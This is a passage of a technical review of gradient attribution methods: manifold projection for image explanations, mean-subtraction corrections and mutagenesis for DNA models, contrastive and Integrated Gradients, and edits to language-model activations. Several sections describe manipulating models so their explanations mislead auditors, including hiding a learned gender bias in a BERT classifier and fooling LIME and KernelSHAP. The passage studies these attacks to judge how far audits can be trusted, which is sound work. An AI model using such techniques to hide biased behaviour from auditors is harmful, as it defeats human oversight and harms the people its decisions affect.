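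### Projecting the altered maps

If retraining mostly changed the normal part of the gradient, removing that part should bring back the original explanation. To test this, Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent directions using nearest neighbours for MNIST and FashionMNIST (200 per image for FashionMNIST) and autoencoders for CIFAR-10.

The decoder half of an autoencoder turns a short code z into an image D(z). Its matrix of derivatives, ∂D/∂z, shows how each pixel responds to each entry of the code. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds perpendicular image directions u₁, u₂, … and ranks them by how strongly the image responds. The researchers kept the first d directions, enough to reconstruct the image well, and computed the projected gradient as

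(u₁·∇f) u₁ + (u₂·∇f) u₂ + … + (u_d·∇f) u_d

After projection, the explanations from the original and retrained networks looked similar on all three datasets and were less noisy than the raw maps. This fits the theory that ordinary training leaves the normal part largely undetermined. Bordt and colleagues likewise found visible structure in the tangent part of attributions and none in the normal part. The projected maps also performed well in a FashionMNIST deletion test that filled in removed pixels from their surroundings to keep the images realistic.

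Anders and colleagues then trained networks to show the 42 in the projected maps. These maps resembled the 42 much less than the altered raw maps did, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight on the objective's explanation term for FashionMNIST. One reason is that changing the tangent part of a gradient changes how the output varies between real images, which the other term in the objective penalises.

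But this test favours projection. A projected MNIST gradient is a combination of only 30 patterns, each 784 pixels in size. A target pointing in a random direction would have about 4 per cent of its squared length in the space of those combinations, so most of it could never appear, whatever the network computed. The failure to draw a 42 therefore does not show that a modeller couldn't draw something else that misleads. A harder test would use a target made from tangent directions, such as a realistic change to a different part of the image.

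Anders and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each CIFAR-10 class, which raises another problem. The directions from a cat autoencoder lead from one cat picture to another. If the features that separate cats from dogs hardly vary among cats, the directions that change those features are nearly perpendicular to the cat surface, and projection removes them, just as it removes gender in the loan example when gender takes only two values.

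### Better estimates of the tangent directions

Anders and colleagues say that estimating tangent directions for datasets such as ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, may make this easier. *GeoEdit* (2026), an image-editing method, makes many small changes to a diffusion model's internal representation of an image and uses the model to generate a picture from each changed version. It estimates the tangent space from the main directions in which these pictures differ. This avoids computing the large derivative matrix that the autoencoder method needs, and *GeoEdit* also provides a bound on the error in the estimated directions.

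*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method for estimating tangent directions from noisy data. Fitting a surface to a few neighbouring points can produce false tangent directions that come from noise. The paper's method instead connects nearby points into a graph, finds functions that change slowly over the whole graph, and uses their gradients as tangent directions. The analysis assumes that the noise is perpendicular to the underlying surface.

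Even a small error in the estimated directions of the manifold can distort the projected gradient when the part of the gradient normal to the manifold is very large, as in the loan example. An auditor therefore needs a limit on the size of the raw gradient as well as a good estimate of the manifold.

### Other explanation methods and audits

Explanation methods that only query the model, without using its gradients, have the same problem. LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on altered inputs, many of which are unlike any real data. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on both methods, in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on these artificial ones. The attack also relies on the freedom to change the model's behavior off the data manifold, although it changes outputs there as well as slopes at the data.

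*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports making targeted changes to the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, without changing its predictions. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes an attack by Noppel and colleagues that does the reverse, changing the prediction while keeping the explanation the same.

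A retrained network may be difficult to detect from its behaviour. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to display a frame as its explanation, then added random noise to its weights to test whether the alteration was fragile. The network's accuracy declined much as the original's did, and the frame remained. They also altered the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images, while maintaining its accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images.

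The theorem by Anders and colleagues compares two models that give the same output for every point on the data manifold. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) credits them with proving that no axiomatic explanation method applied after training can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, which is a broader conclusion than the mathematics supports. In the loan example, both models refuse every woman, and an auditor can discover that from the decisions without looking at gradients.

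## DNA sequence classifiers and the constraint on their inputs

In the examples of the bank and the retrained image classifiers, someone deliberately made the gradients misleading, but networks that read DNA can have a similar free component in their gradients without any tampering. The constraint on their inputs is known exactly, so there is no data manifold to estimate. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) identified this source of noise and proposed a one-line code correction.

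### Four numbers for each letter

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). This is called one-hot encoding. A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers, and the four numbers at each position always add up to 1.

Take any network with output f, choose one position in the sequence, and change the output to

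f + c (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every possible sequence, so the new term doesn't change any prediction. But it adds c to all four components of the gradient at that position. Each position can have its own c, so the gradient for a 200-letter sequence can be changed freely in 200 directions.

An ordinary network can contain such a term without any extra parts. For a unit in the first layer, adding c to the four weights for one position and subtracting c from the unit's bias does not change its output for any sequence. The training data therefore cannot determine c.

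### Subtracting the mean

Majdandzic and colleagues propose correcting the gradient by subtracting, at each position, the mean of its four components. Suppose the gradient at some position is (1.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8). The mean is 1.0, so the corrected gradient is (0.9, −0.1, −0.6, −0.2). If the network also contained the extra term with c = 10, the raw gradient would be (11.9, 10.9, 10.4, 10.8) and its mean would be 11.0, so the corrected gradient would be the same.

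They derive the formula geometrically. If we read the four numbers as probabilities, the allowed combinations form a simplex, a flat surface on which the numbers add up to 1. The unit vector perpendicular to this surface is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The correction subtracts the gradient's component along n, which is (G·n)n, or (1, 1, 1, 1) in the example. It is thus a tangent projection with a known normal direction, and it works on the input gradient much as subtracting the mean logit works on the output.

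Genomics papers often multiply the gradient by the input, which keeps only the component for the letter present. In the example, the correction lowers the score of the A from 1.9 to 0.9. If the letter were a C with the same gradient, its score would change from 0.9 to −0.1, and it would go from seeming to support the prediction to seeming to count slightly against it. The correction doesn't change the differences between components, so C's component is 1.0 below A's both before and after.

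### The size of the free component

Majdandzic and colleagues measure how much of the gradient points off the simplex by calculating the angle α between the gradient and the simplex at each position, using sin α = G·n / ‖G‖. In the example, sin α is 2.0/2.28, so α is about 61 degrees. They report how often large angles occur in a convolutional network trained on artificial sequences, and they find similar proportions in networks trained on real data. They conclude that the learned functions largely align with the simplex.

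A comparison with chance makes this conclusion doubtful. If the four components formed a vector pointing in a random direction, large angles would be about as common:

| Angle to the simplex | Positions in trained networks | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

There is some sign of alignment at the positions that matter most, which are those inside motifs, the short patterns that DNA-binding proteins recognise. In an earlier workshop paper, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, Majdandzic and Koo (2021) found that the angles at these positions had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, compared with about 33 for random directions. The spread was wider at other positions.

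Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to more off-simplex gradient after training, as Melamed and colleagues' theory predicts. The penalty on weight size in these experiments had a strength of only one millionth, so it probably did little to reduce this effect.

### Recovering known motifs

The main test used artificial DNA because its designers know where the motifs are. Majdandzic and colleagues inserted motifs into 20,000 random sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs drawn from the motifs of five human proteins, while negative sequences drew from a pool that also included 100 other motifs. They trained four types of convolutional network to tell the classes apart, 50 times each from different random starting weights. Each network had a single sigmoid output, so a shift shared by all logits could not affect the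 results.

They then compared the attribution maps with the true motif positions, before and after the correction. They measured the cosine similarity between the map and the motifs, and used AUROC and AUPR to measure how well the scores of the letters present in the sequence separate motif positions from background positions. The correction consistently improved all three measures, for plain gradients and for three methods that average gradients, including SmoothGrad. As with the tax term in the loan model, averaging over noisy inputs alone does not remove the extra term.

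The correction was bound to improve cosine similarity. The reference map is the motif's letter probabilities minus 0.25, so its four entries at each position sum to zero. Subtracting the mean from the gradient shortens it without changing its dot product with this map, so the cosine similarity must rise if it was already positive. AUROC and AUPR are not guaranteed to improve, so their improvement is better evidence that the correction removes noise.

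The 2023 paper describes the improvement as substantial, but Majdandzic and Koo had called it "quite modest, though very consistent" two years earlier. The more cautious description fits the geometry better. At a position with angle α, the correction can raise the cosine similarity by at most 1 − cos α, which is 0.09 at 25 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. It also removes only one of the four directions at each position, so if a gradient's noise is equally strong in every direction, three-quarters of the noise's squared length remains.

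For real DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues trained networks on data from ten experiments that recorded where particular proteins bind in human cells. The true importance of each letter in this data is unknown, so they used the average map of 50 similar networks instead. At motif positions with large angles, the correction moved individual maps closer to this average. But averaging 50 networks cancels most of any random off-simplex component, so removing that component from a single map would bring it closer to the average even if the average were wrong about the motifs.

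They also show corrected maps from several published types of network, including DeepSTARR, which predicts the activity of regulatory DNA, and Basset, which predicts DNA accessibility in 161 cell types and tissues. Known motifs look cleaner in these maps, but the researchers selected sequences that had large angles and showed a compelling improvement, so the maps do not represent typical results. Among networks that predict a signal along the sequence, those working in steps of 32 letters benefited more than those working letter by letter, whose maps showed the motifs better before correction.

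The correction often makes little visible difference, because many large angles occur at positions where all the scores are small. It changes the scores most where the four components are all positive or all negative, as in (1.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8). It can't help if the network has learned a distorted version of a motif, or if a motif has appeared in the background by chance. Majdandzic and colleagues still recommend always applying it, since it takes almost no computation and they rarely saw a map look worse afterwards.

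### Sequences are isolated points

Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex. A point halfway between A and C, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), satisfies the constraint but is not a letter, so no training example contains it. The outputs on real sequences therefore determine the differences in output between sequences, but not any component of the gradient. The case for the correction wrongly assumes that the data determine the part of the gradient along the simplex.

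Adding k x_A(1 − x_A) to the output changes the gradient without changing the prediction on any sequence. The term is zero when x_A is 0 or 1, but where the letter is A it subtracts k from the first component of the gradient. With k = 1.2, the gradient in the example changes from (1.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8). Subtracting the new mean, 0.7, gives a corrected gradient of (0, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1), so the score for A drops from the largest to zero. Similar terms in x_C, x_G and x_T can change the other components, so the whole gradient can be changed freely. The cubic term that could hide gender in the loan model also relies on the input taking only isolated values.

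There is still a reason to trust the part of the gradient along the simplex more. Suppose the output falls by 1.0 when an A becomes a C. The slope along the straight line from A to C must then average −1.0, although it can take any value at the A end. No sequence lies off the simplex, so the outputs do not fix even an average slope in that direction. The corrected gradient will be close to the real differences if the network is close to linear between letters, but the constraint does not guarantee this.

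### Mutating one letter at a time

*In silico* saturation mutagenesis (ISM) finds the differences directly by replacing each letter with each of the three alternatives, running the network on every altered sequence, and recording how the output changes. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, call it the most commonly applied attribution method for networks that predict function from sequence. As Majdandzic and colleagues point out, ISM needs no correction, because it never evaluates the network off the simplex. The term k x_A(1 − x_A) does not affect it either. Suppose replacing the A in the example with C, G or T changes the output by −1.0, −1.5 or −1.1. ISM gives these numbers with or without the extra term, whereas the corrected gradient with k = 1.2 would predict changes of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1.

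The main drawback of ISM is its running time, according to *fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje), which presents a faster algorithm for convolutional networks. ISM has to run the network on each of the 600 single-letter mutants of a 200-letter sequence, while a gradient needs one backward pass. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter*, a study of a stretch of bacterial DNA that controls a gene, scanned 156 positions in each of 1,000 sequences, which meant evaluating 468,000 mutants.

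Sasse and colleagues reduce the cost by estimating ISM from the gradient. To first order, replacing the present letter r with another letter b changes the output by G_b − G_r. Sasse and colleagues also connect this estimate to the mean-subtraction correction. The link is easiest to see if each letter's score is its predicted output minus the average over all four letters, which is how *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* defines ISM scores. Replacing the outputs with their first-order estimates gives

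(f + G_b − G_r) − (f + mean of G − G_r) = G_b − mean of G

This is exactly the corrected gradient, so the correction can be justified as a fast estimate of mutation effects without claiming that the data determine the gradient. Sasse and colleagues found that their estimates resembled true ISM scores about as closely as different models' ISM scores resemble one another. However, the accuracy depends on the network. In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) found that their network for recognising protein-coding RNA was hard to approximate this way, and developed a method that uses gradients from more than one point.

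Subtracting the mean is one of several conventions. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* instead subtracts the output for the reference letter, which in the example gives scores of 0, −1.0, −1.5 and −1.1. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025) averages the effects of the three possible replacements for the letter present and reverses the sign, which gives that letter a score of 1.2. This score is always 4/3 of the letter's mean-subtracted score, which is 0.9 in the example, so the two conventions rank the positions in a sequence in the same order.

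ISM also has weaknesses. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough, changing a letter in one copy has little effect, so both copies look unimportant. Testing pairs of mutations would reveal the redundancy, but a 200-letter sequence has 179,100 pairs. Mutants are valid DNA but may be absent from the training data, so two networks whose predictions match on every natural sequence can still differ on mutants. However, biologists can make a mutant and measure it, as the bacterial study did to check predicted effects, whereas they can't make a DNA molecule whose letter is 1.01 parts A.

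### Genomics practice in 2025 and 2026

In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review from Koo's laboratory, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) still list off-simplex gradients as a source of noise that the correction can reduce, but they treat it as one problem among several. A network can predict well even if its output changes erratically from one sequence to the next, which makes its gradients unstable whether or not one subtracts the mean.

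The gradient correction is related to gauge fixing, which *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (2025) applies to simpler models that assign a parameter to each letter at each position. Some changes to these parameters don't affect any prediction, so data can't fully determine the parameters, and the undetermined differences have no biological meaning. A common remedy, described in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, is to require the parameters at each position to add up to zero. For a model that simply adds up its parameters, this is the same as subtracting the mean from the gradient.

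Some studies describe gradient maps without this correction. *Deep learning-based investigation of chloroplast translation regulatory sequences* adds up the absolute values of the four gradient components at each position. In the running example, this total is 4.0 for the raw gradient and 1.8 for the corrected one. With c = 10, the raw total would be 44.0. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* multiplies the gradient by the one-hot input, which would give the A a score of 1.9.

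Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, criticise more broadly how the field checks its explanations. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and found that 86 per cent relied on a single interpretation method, while fewer than 3 per cent tested their interpretations in the laboratory. They then compared five methods, including ISM but not plain gradients, on three large DNA models trained to predict the binding of five proteins. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4.

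The methods recovered the known binding motifs of one protein, CTCF, reasonably well. But all five almost completely missed the motifs of SP1 and TBP, whose binding sites lie in regions unusually rich in particular letters. ISM missed them even though it uses only valid sequences. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the explanations, but the models may recognise these regions by their overall mix of letters, in which case an accurate explanation would not single out the motif.

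## Gradients at the word embeddings and hidden activations of language models

Words, like DNA letters, are isolated inputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary token. An input gradient for text contains the derivatives of an output with respect to the entries of these embeddings. It describes how the output changes when an embedding moves slightly, to a vector that is not in the table and so cannot come from any text.

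Researchers usually reduce the gradient to one score per token, often by taking its dot product with the embedding. If the embedding of "dog" is (1, 2) and the gradient there is (3, 1), the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. To first order, this is how much the output would fall if the embedding were replaced with (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any word.

As with DNA, a model's outputs on text do not determine the gradient at any embedding. The gradient at "dog" could change from (3, 1) to (0, 5), doubling the score to 10, without changing the output for any text. Subtracting the mean removed one undetermined direction in the DNA networks, but embeddings generally have no such direction to remove, because the embeddings of tens of thousands of tokens seldom all lie on one flat surface.

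### A second network that dominates the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that real text classifiers can have misleading gradients of this kind. They combined each classifier with a second network that had large gradients on irrelevant words but little effect on the predictions. In one version the large gradients fell on the first word of the text, and in another on stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". The original classifiers were versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, adapted to four tasks:

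- deciding whether a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- answering questions about a passage
- deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician

The score in the table is accuracy, except for question answering, where it is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The last two columns give the percentage of texts in which the highest-ranked token was the first word or a stop word, before and after the combination.

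| Task | Original score | Score, first-word version | Score, stop-word version | First word ranked top | Stop word ranked top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 13.9 → 97.2 |
| Inference | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 5.1 → 79.2 |
| Questions | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 12.1 → 40.8 |
| Biographies | 95.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 2.9 → 87.9 |

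The combined and original classifiers gave the same prediction for 99 per cent of the reviews and 98 per cent of the inference examples. Wang and colleagues also tried retraining the classifier itself to have misleading gradients, as Heo and colleagues did with images, but this noticeably reduced accuracy in preliminary experiments.

Wang and colleagues used the biography classifier to test whether the method could hide a bias. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from its training data so that it would learn to use gender. In the original classifier, pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15 per cent more attribution than the average token. In the stop-word version they received 56 per cent less, although accuracy hardly changed.

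SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the embeddings, gave little protection, and the first word still ranked top in 98.3 per cent of reviews. The noisy copies are not embeddings of any word, so the second network can affect the output there without changing a prediction on text. Integrated Gradients was much less affected, with the first word ranking top in 2.8 per cent of reviews, compared with 2.2 per cent before. The share rose to 47.8 per cent when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

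The gradients also disrupted two procedures that edit the text. One removes the lowest-ranked tokens until the prediction changes, so the remaining tokens should be the important ones. For reviews, the share of stop words among the remaining tokens rose from 22 to 62 per cent. The other, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose which words to replace to change the prediction. With the original classifier, one replacement changed the prediction for 31.7 per cent of reviews. With the first-word version, HotFlip typically began by replacing the first word to no effect, and a similar share of reviews needed two replacements.

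### Activations that do not span the whole space

Gradients can also be computed with respect to a model's hidden activations, the vectors that each layer produces. These gradients estimate how editing the activations would change an output. Researchers often describe activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. They may look for features whose activity correlates with some behaviour of the model, then try to change that behaviour by adding a feature's direction (steering) or removing its contribution (ablation).

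Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether such correlations determine the effect of an edit. Let H be the activation for a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ the edit added to H. The edit's attribution is its first-order effect, Δ·∇F(H), averaged over the prompts.

Suppose two prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the outputs 1 and 3. The function F = h₁ fits both, and so does h₁ + t h₂ for any number t, because h₂ is zero for both prompts. The edit (0, 0.5) has an attribution of 0 under the first function and 0.5t under the second. The second attribution can be any real number, such as 5 when t = 10 or −5 when t = −10, so no statistic computed from the two activations and outputs can determine even its sign. The edit (0.5, 0), by contrast, has an attribution of 0.5 for every t.

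The general proof has the same form. Guo and colleagues present it as an extension of Anders and colleagues' argument about input gradients. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let ζ be any vector perpendicular to V. Adding ζ·(H − H₁) to F, where H₁ is one of the observed activations, changes no observed output but adds ζ to the gradient everywhere. If the edit's average over the prompts lies outside V, choosing ζ appropriately can give the edit's attribution any real value.

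The main condition is that adding any linear function to F must give another function in the set under consideration. A known limit on how steep F can be would break this condition, and someone could use it to confine the attribution to a range. A limit on curvature would not help, because linear functions have no curvature. The other, technical conditions are that F has a continuous gradient and does not grow too fast, and that the average squared sizes of the edit and the gradient are finite.

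This freedom disappears when the average edit lies in V, as it always does when the activations span the whole space. In the example, adding a third prompt with activation (2, 1) and output 2 removes the freedom. The function h₁ + t h₂ equals 2 + t at that activation, so t must be zero to match the output.

Adding a curved term to F can still change the attribution. The term 6h₂(h₂ − 1) is zero at all three activations, but its slopes along h₂ are −6, −6 and 6, so adding it lowers the average slope by 2. We can rule out such terms only if F is known to be linear or the activations fill a region, as in the loan example with varying tax deductions.

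Researchers often have far fewer prompts than the activations have dimensions. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The observed activations in each group therefore spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger sample could span more dimensions, so this does not show that the activations from all possible prompts lie in a low-dimensional space.

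### Changing the hidden coordinates

Even when the activations span the whole space, two models with identical outputs can describe the same information in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor work out how far this freedom goes at the last layer, where the logit of token i is the dot product of the final activation h with a weight vector w_i. Suppose two models with activations of the same size give the same softmax probabilities on a set of inputs. They prove that an invertible matrix A and a vector c must then exist such that the second model's activations and weight vectors are

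h′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹h and w_i′ = Aw_i + c

The proof requires that the activations span the space and that the differences between weight vectors span it in both models. It subtracts one token's logit from all the others to remove the common shift, then solves for A from the remaining dot products.

For example, let h = (2, 1), w₁ = (3, 3) and w₂ = (1, 0), so the logits are 9 and 2. Halving the first entry of h and doubling the first entry of each weight vector does not change the logits. Adding c = (0, 10) to both weight vectors then raises the logits to 19 and 12, but their difference, which determines the probabilities, is still 7.

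The gradient of the first logit with respect to h is w₁, so it changes from (3, 3) to (6, 13). The gradient of the difference between the two logits doesn't depend on c, but it changes from (2, 3) to (4, 3), so the first hidden unit now ranks above the second. Subtracting logits therefore removes the effect of the common shift but not the effect of the choice of coordinates. The change of coordinates affects only gradients at hidden activations. Apart from the common shift, each logit is still the same function of the model's input, so the input gradient of a logit difference stays the same.

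### The difference between two tokens' logits

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, recommend comparing the predicted token with a specific alternative, which they call the foil. Instead of the gradient of the predicted token's logit, they take

∇(z_target − z_foil)

They then either sum the absolute values of its entries at each input token or take its dot product with the token's embedding. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* had already applied foils to text classifiers, by projecting the hidden representation onto a space that contrasts two labels.

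Their reason is that a single explanation mixes many kinds of evidence. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually give the most weight to the token just before the prediction. Here that token is "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The important word is "dog" when explaining why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking".

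Taking the difference also cancels any shift shared by all logits. This matters for language models because training with Adam can leave a large mean weight vector in the last layer, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found.

Evidence shared by some tokens is different from a shift shared by all of them. Suppose "dog" and "from" have the following gradient scores:

| Quantity differentiated | "dog" | "from" |
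|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 2 | 4 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 2 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "bark" | 0 | 4 |

A common shift could change the first row but not the other two. But the 4 for "from" in the first row is not a common shift, because "from" makes "barking" and "crying" more likely relative to "bark". This influence doesn't show up when "crying" is the foil. A contrastive score compares only two tokens, so an explanation that uses one has to name the foil.

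Yin and Neubig tested whether the scores identified the evidence in a sentence that determines which next word is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They tested GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, on 12 sets of sentence pairs covering five grammatical phenomena. The contrastive scores generally agreed better with the known evidence, while the ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. In most cases, the improvement was larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

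They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6 per cent with contrastive ones. The difference between the two kinds of score is statistically significant but small. Neither experiment shows how much of the benefit came from cancelling a common shift, because subtracting the foil's logit also removes evidence that the two words share. A comparison with the gradient of the target's log-probability, which a common shift also cannot affect, would help separate these two effects.

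Contrastive gradients would not have exposed the combined review classifiers, because Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, which already cancels shifts common to all the logits. With two classes, the loss gradient is a multiple of the gradient of the logit difference. The multiple has no effect on the paper's scores, which are absolute values rescaled to add to one. The logit difference would therefore have given identical scores, and the first word would still have ranked top in 99.5 per cent of reviews.

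### Gradients as facts about one network

A model's weights determine its gradient at every activation, even if its outputs do not. Someone with access to the weights can therefore object that other models with the same outputs are irrelevant. Guo and colleagues agree. Their result concerns what can be learned from observed activations and outputs, and they use gradients to supply the information these lack.

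They tested the gradients by editing activations in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with predictions from a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activity across prompts. For small steering steps, the median ratio of the actual effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001, while the probe's coefficients were typically more than a hundred times too large. The gradient was almost guaranteed to do well here, since a derivative is defined by the effect of small steps.

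Removing a feature is a better test. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the larger Gemma model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure of association barely changed this probability, but removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results, although the researchers picked this example after seeing the overall findings. Gradients became unreliable for large edits, and their predictions failed for most features when the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest observed activity.

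The objection therefore holds when we want to know what a small edit to the activations will do. An engineer who plans to steer a model needs to know how it responds to activations that text may never produce, and the gradient measures this directly.

It is much weaker when the question is which words a prediction relied on. The gradients of Wang and colleagues' combined classifiers also describe those networks accurately, since a small change to the first word's embedding would have a large effect on the output relative to the size of the change. But nobody can make that change by typing text, and when HotFlip replaced the first word with another real word, the prediction often stayed the same.

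Lee and Kondor point out that a model's hidden coordinates are not part of the information it represents, even when we work with a single trained model. Which hidden unit has the largest gradient depends on the choice of coordinates. The effect of an edit stays the same in any coordinates if the edit is converted along with the activations, because the change of coordinates A then cancels in the dot product between the edit and the gradient of a logit difference.

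Replacing a word and running the fixed model again tests claims about words more directly than gradients do. Like mutating a DNA letter, this compares outputs on inputs that can occur, although the result depends on the replacement and the new sentence may be unusual.

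## Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path

Like replacing a word, Integrated Gradients compares the outputs at two inputs, the original and a reference. It then uses the gradients along a path between them to divide the difference in output among the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the method because the gradient at one input can be zero for a feature that matters. Their example is a network with a single input x and the output 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

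### Definition and a worked example

The user first chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image classifiers and an embedding of zeros for text. If F is the output, the score of feature i is

(x_i − x_i′) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

Software estimates the average from the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were more than enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact value.

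The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, because adding up the slopes along a line gives the total change in output. In the network with one input, a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1 at x = 2, where the plain gradient is zero.

For the logit z_A = x₁² + 3x₂, take the input (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁, which grows from 0 to 4 along the line from the baseline to the input and averages 2, so x₁ scores 2 × 2 = 4. The derivative with respect to x₂ is always 3, so x₂ scores 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 10, which is the logit's value at (2, 2) minus its value at the origin. The plain gradient at (2, 2) is (4, 3), which ranks x₁ first instead. Multiplying it by the input gives (8, 6), which adds up to 14.

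### The choice of baseline and path

The scores depend on the baseline even when the model and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because x₁ no longer changes along the path. Any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

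The scores can also depend on the path. For the product x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ has no effect on the product while x₂ is zero. The opposite order gives all the credit to x₁, and both paths satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues use axioms to justify a straight-line path. They cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which derives path methods from four requirements. These are completeness, implementation invariance, a zero score for any feature that the function ignores, and linearity, which means that a weighted sum of functions receives the same weighted sum of scores. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. Sarpong and Commey note that work from 2025 derives Integrated Gradients from three further sets of axioms,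 but that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also do not determine the baseline.

### Adding a function to every logit

Adding the same function g to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged, also adds the Integrated Gradients scores of g to each logit's scores. The total changes by g(x) − g(x′). Take the logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

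| Function added to both logits | Scores for f₁ | Total for f₁ | Scores for p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.38, 0) |
| 5x₂ | (2, 5) | 7 | (0.38, 0) |
| 5x₂ − 5x₁ | (−3, 5) | 2 | (0.38, 0) |

The function 5x₂ − 5x₁ is zero at both the input and the baseline, so the total for f₁ stays at 2. But x₁, the only feature that affects the probabilities, now seems to count against the first class. Checking that the scores add up wouldn't reveal the problem. More generally, a linear g with weights w_i adds w_i(x_i − x_i′) to the score of feature i. For a given input, a suitable g can therefore give any score to any feature that differs from the baseline.

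Using probabilities removes this freedom, because g doesn't change them at any point on the path. Using the difference between two logits would also remove the effect of g. Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for an output between 0 and 1. Saturation is less of a problem for Integrated Gradients than for the plain gradient. At (5, 0), the derivative of p₁ with respect to x₁ is only about 0.00009, but Integrated Gradients from the origin gives x₁ a score of about 0.5, the full rise in probability.

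### Models that agree on the data

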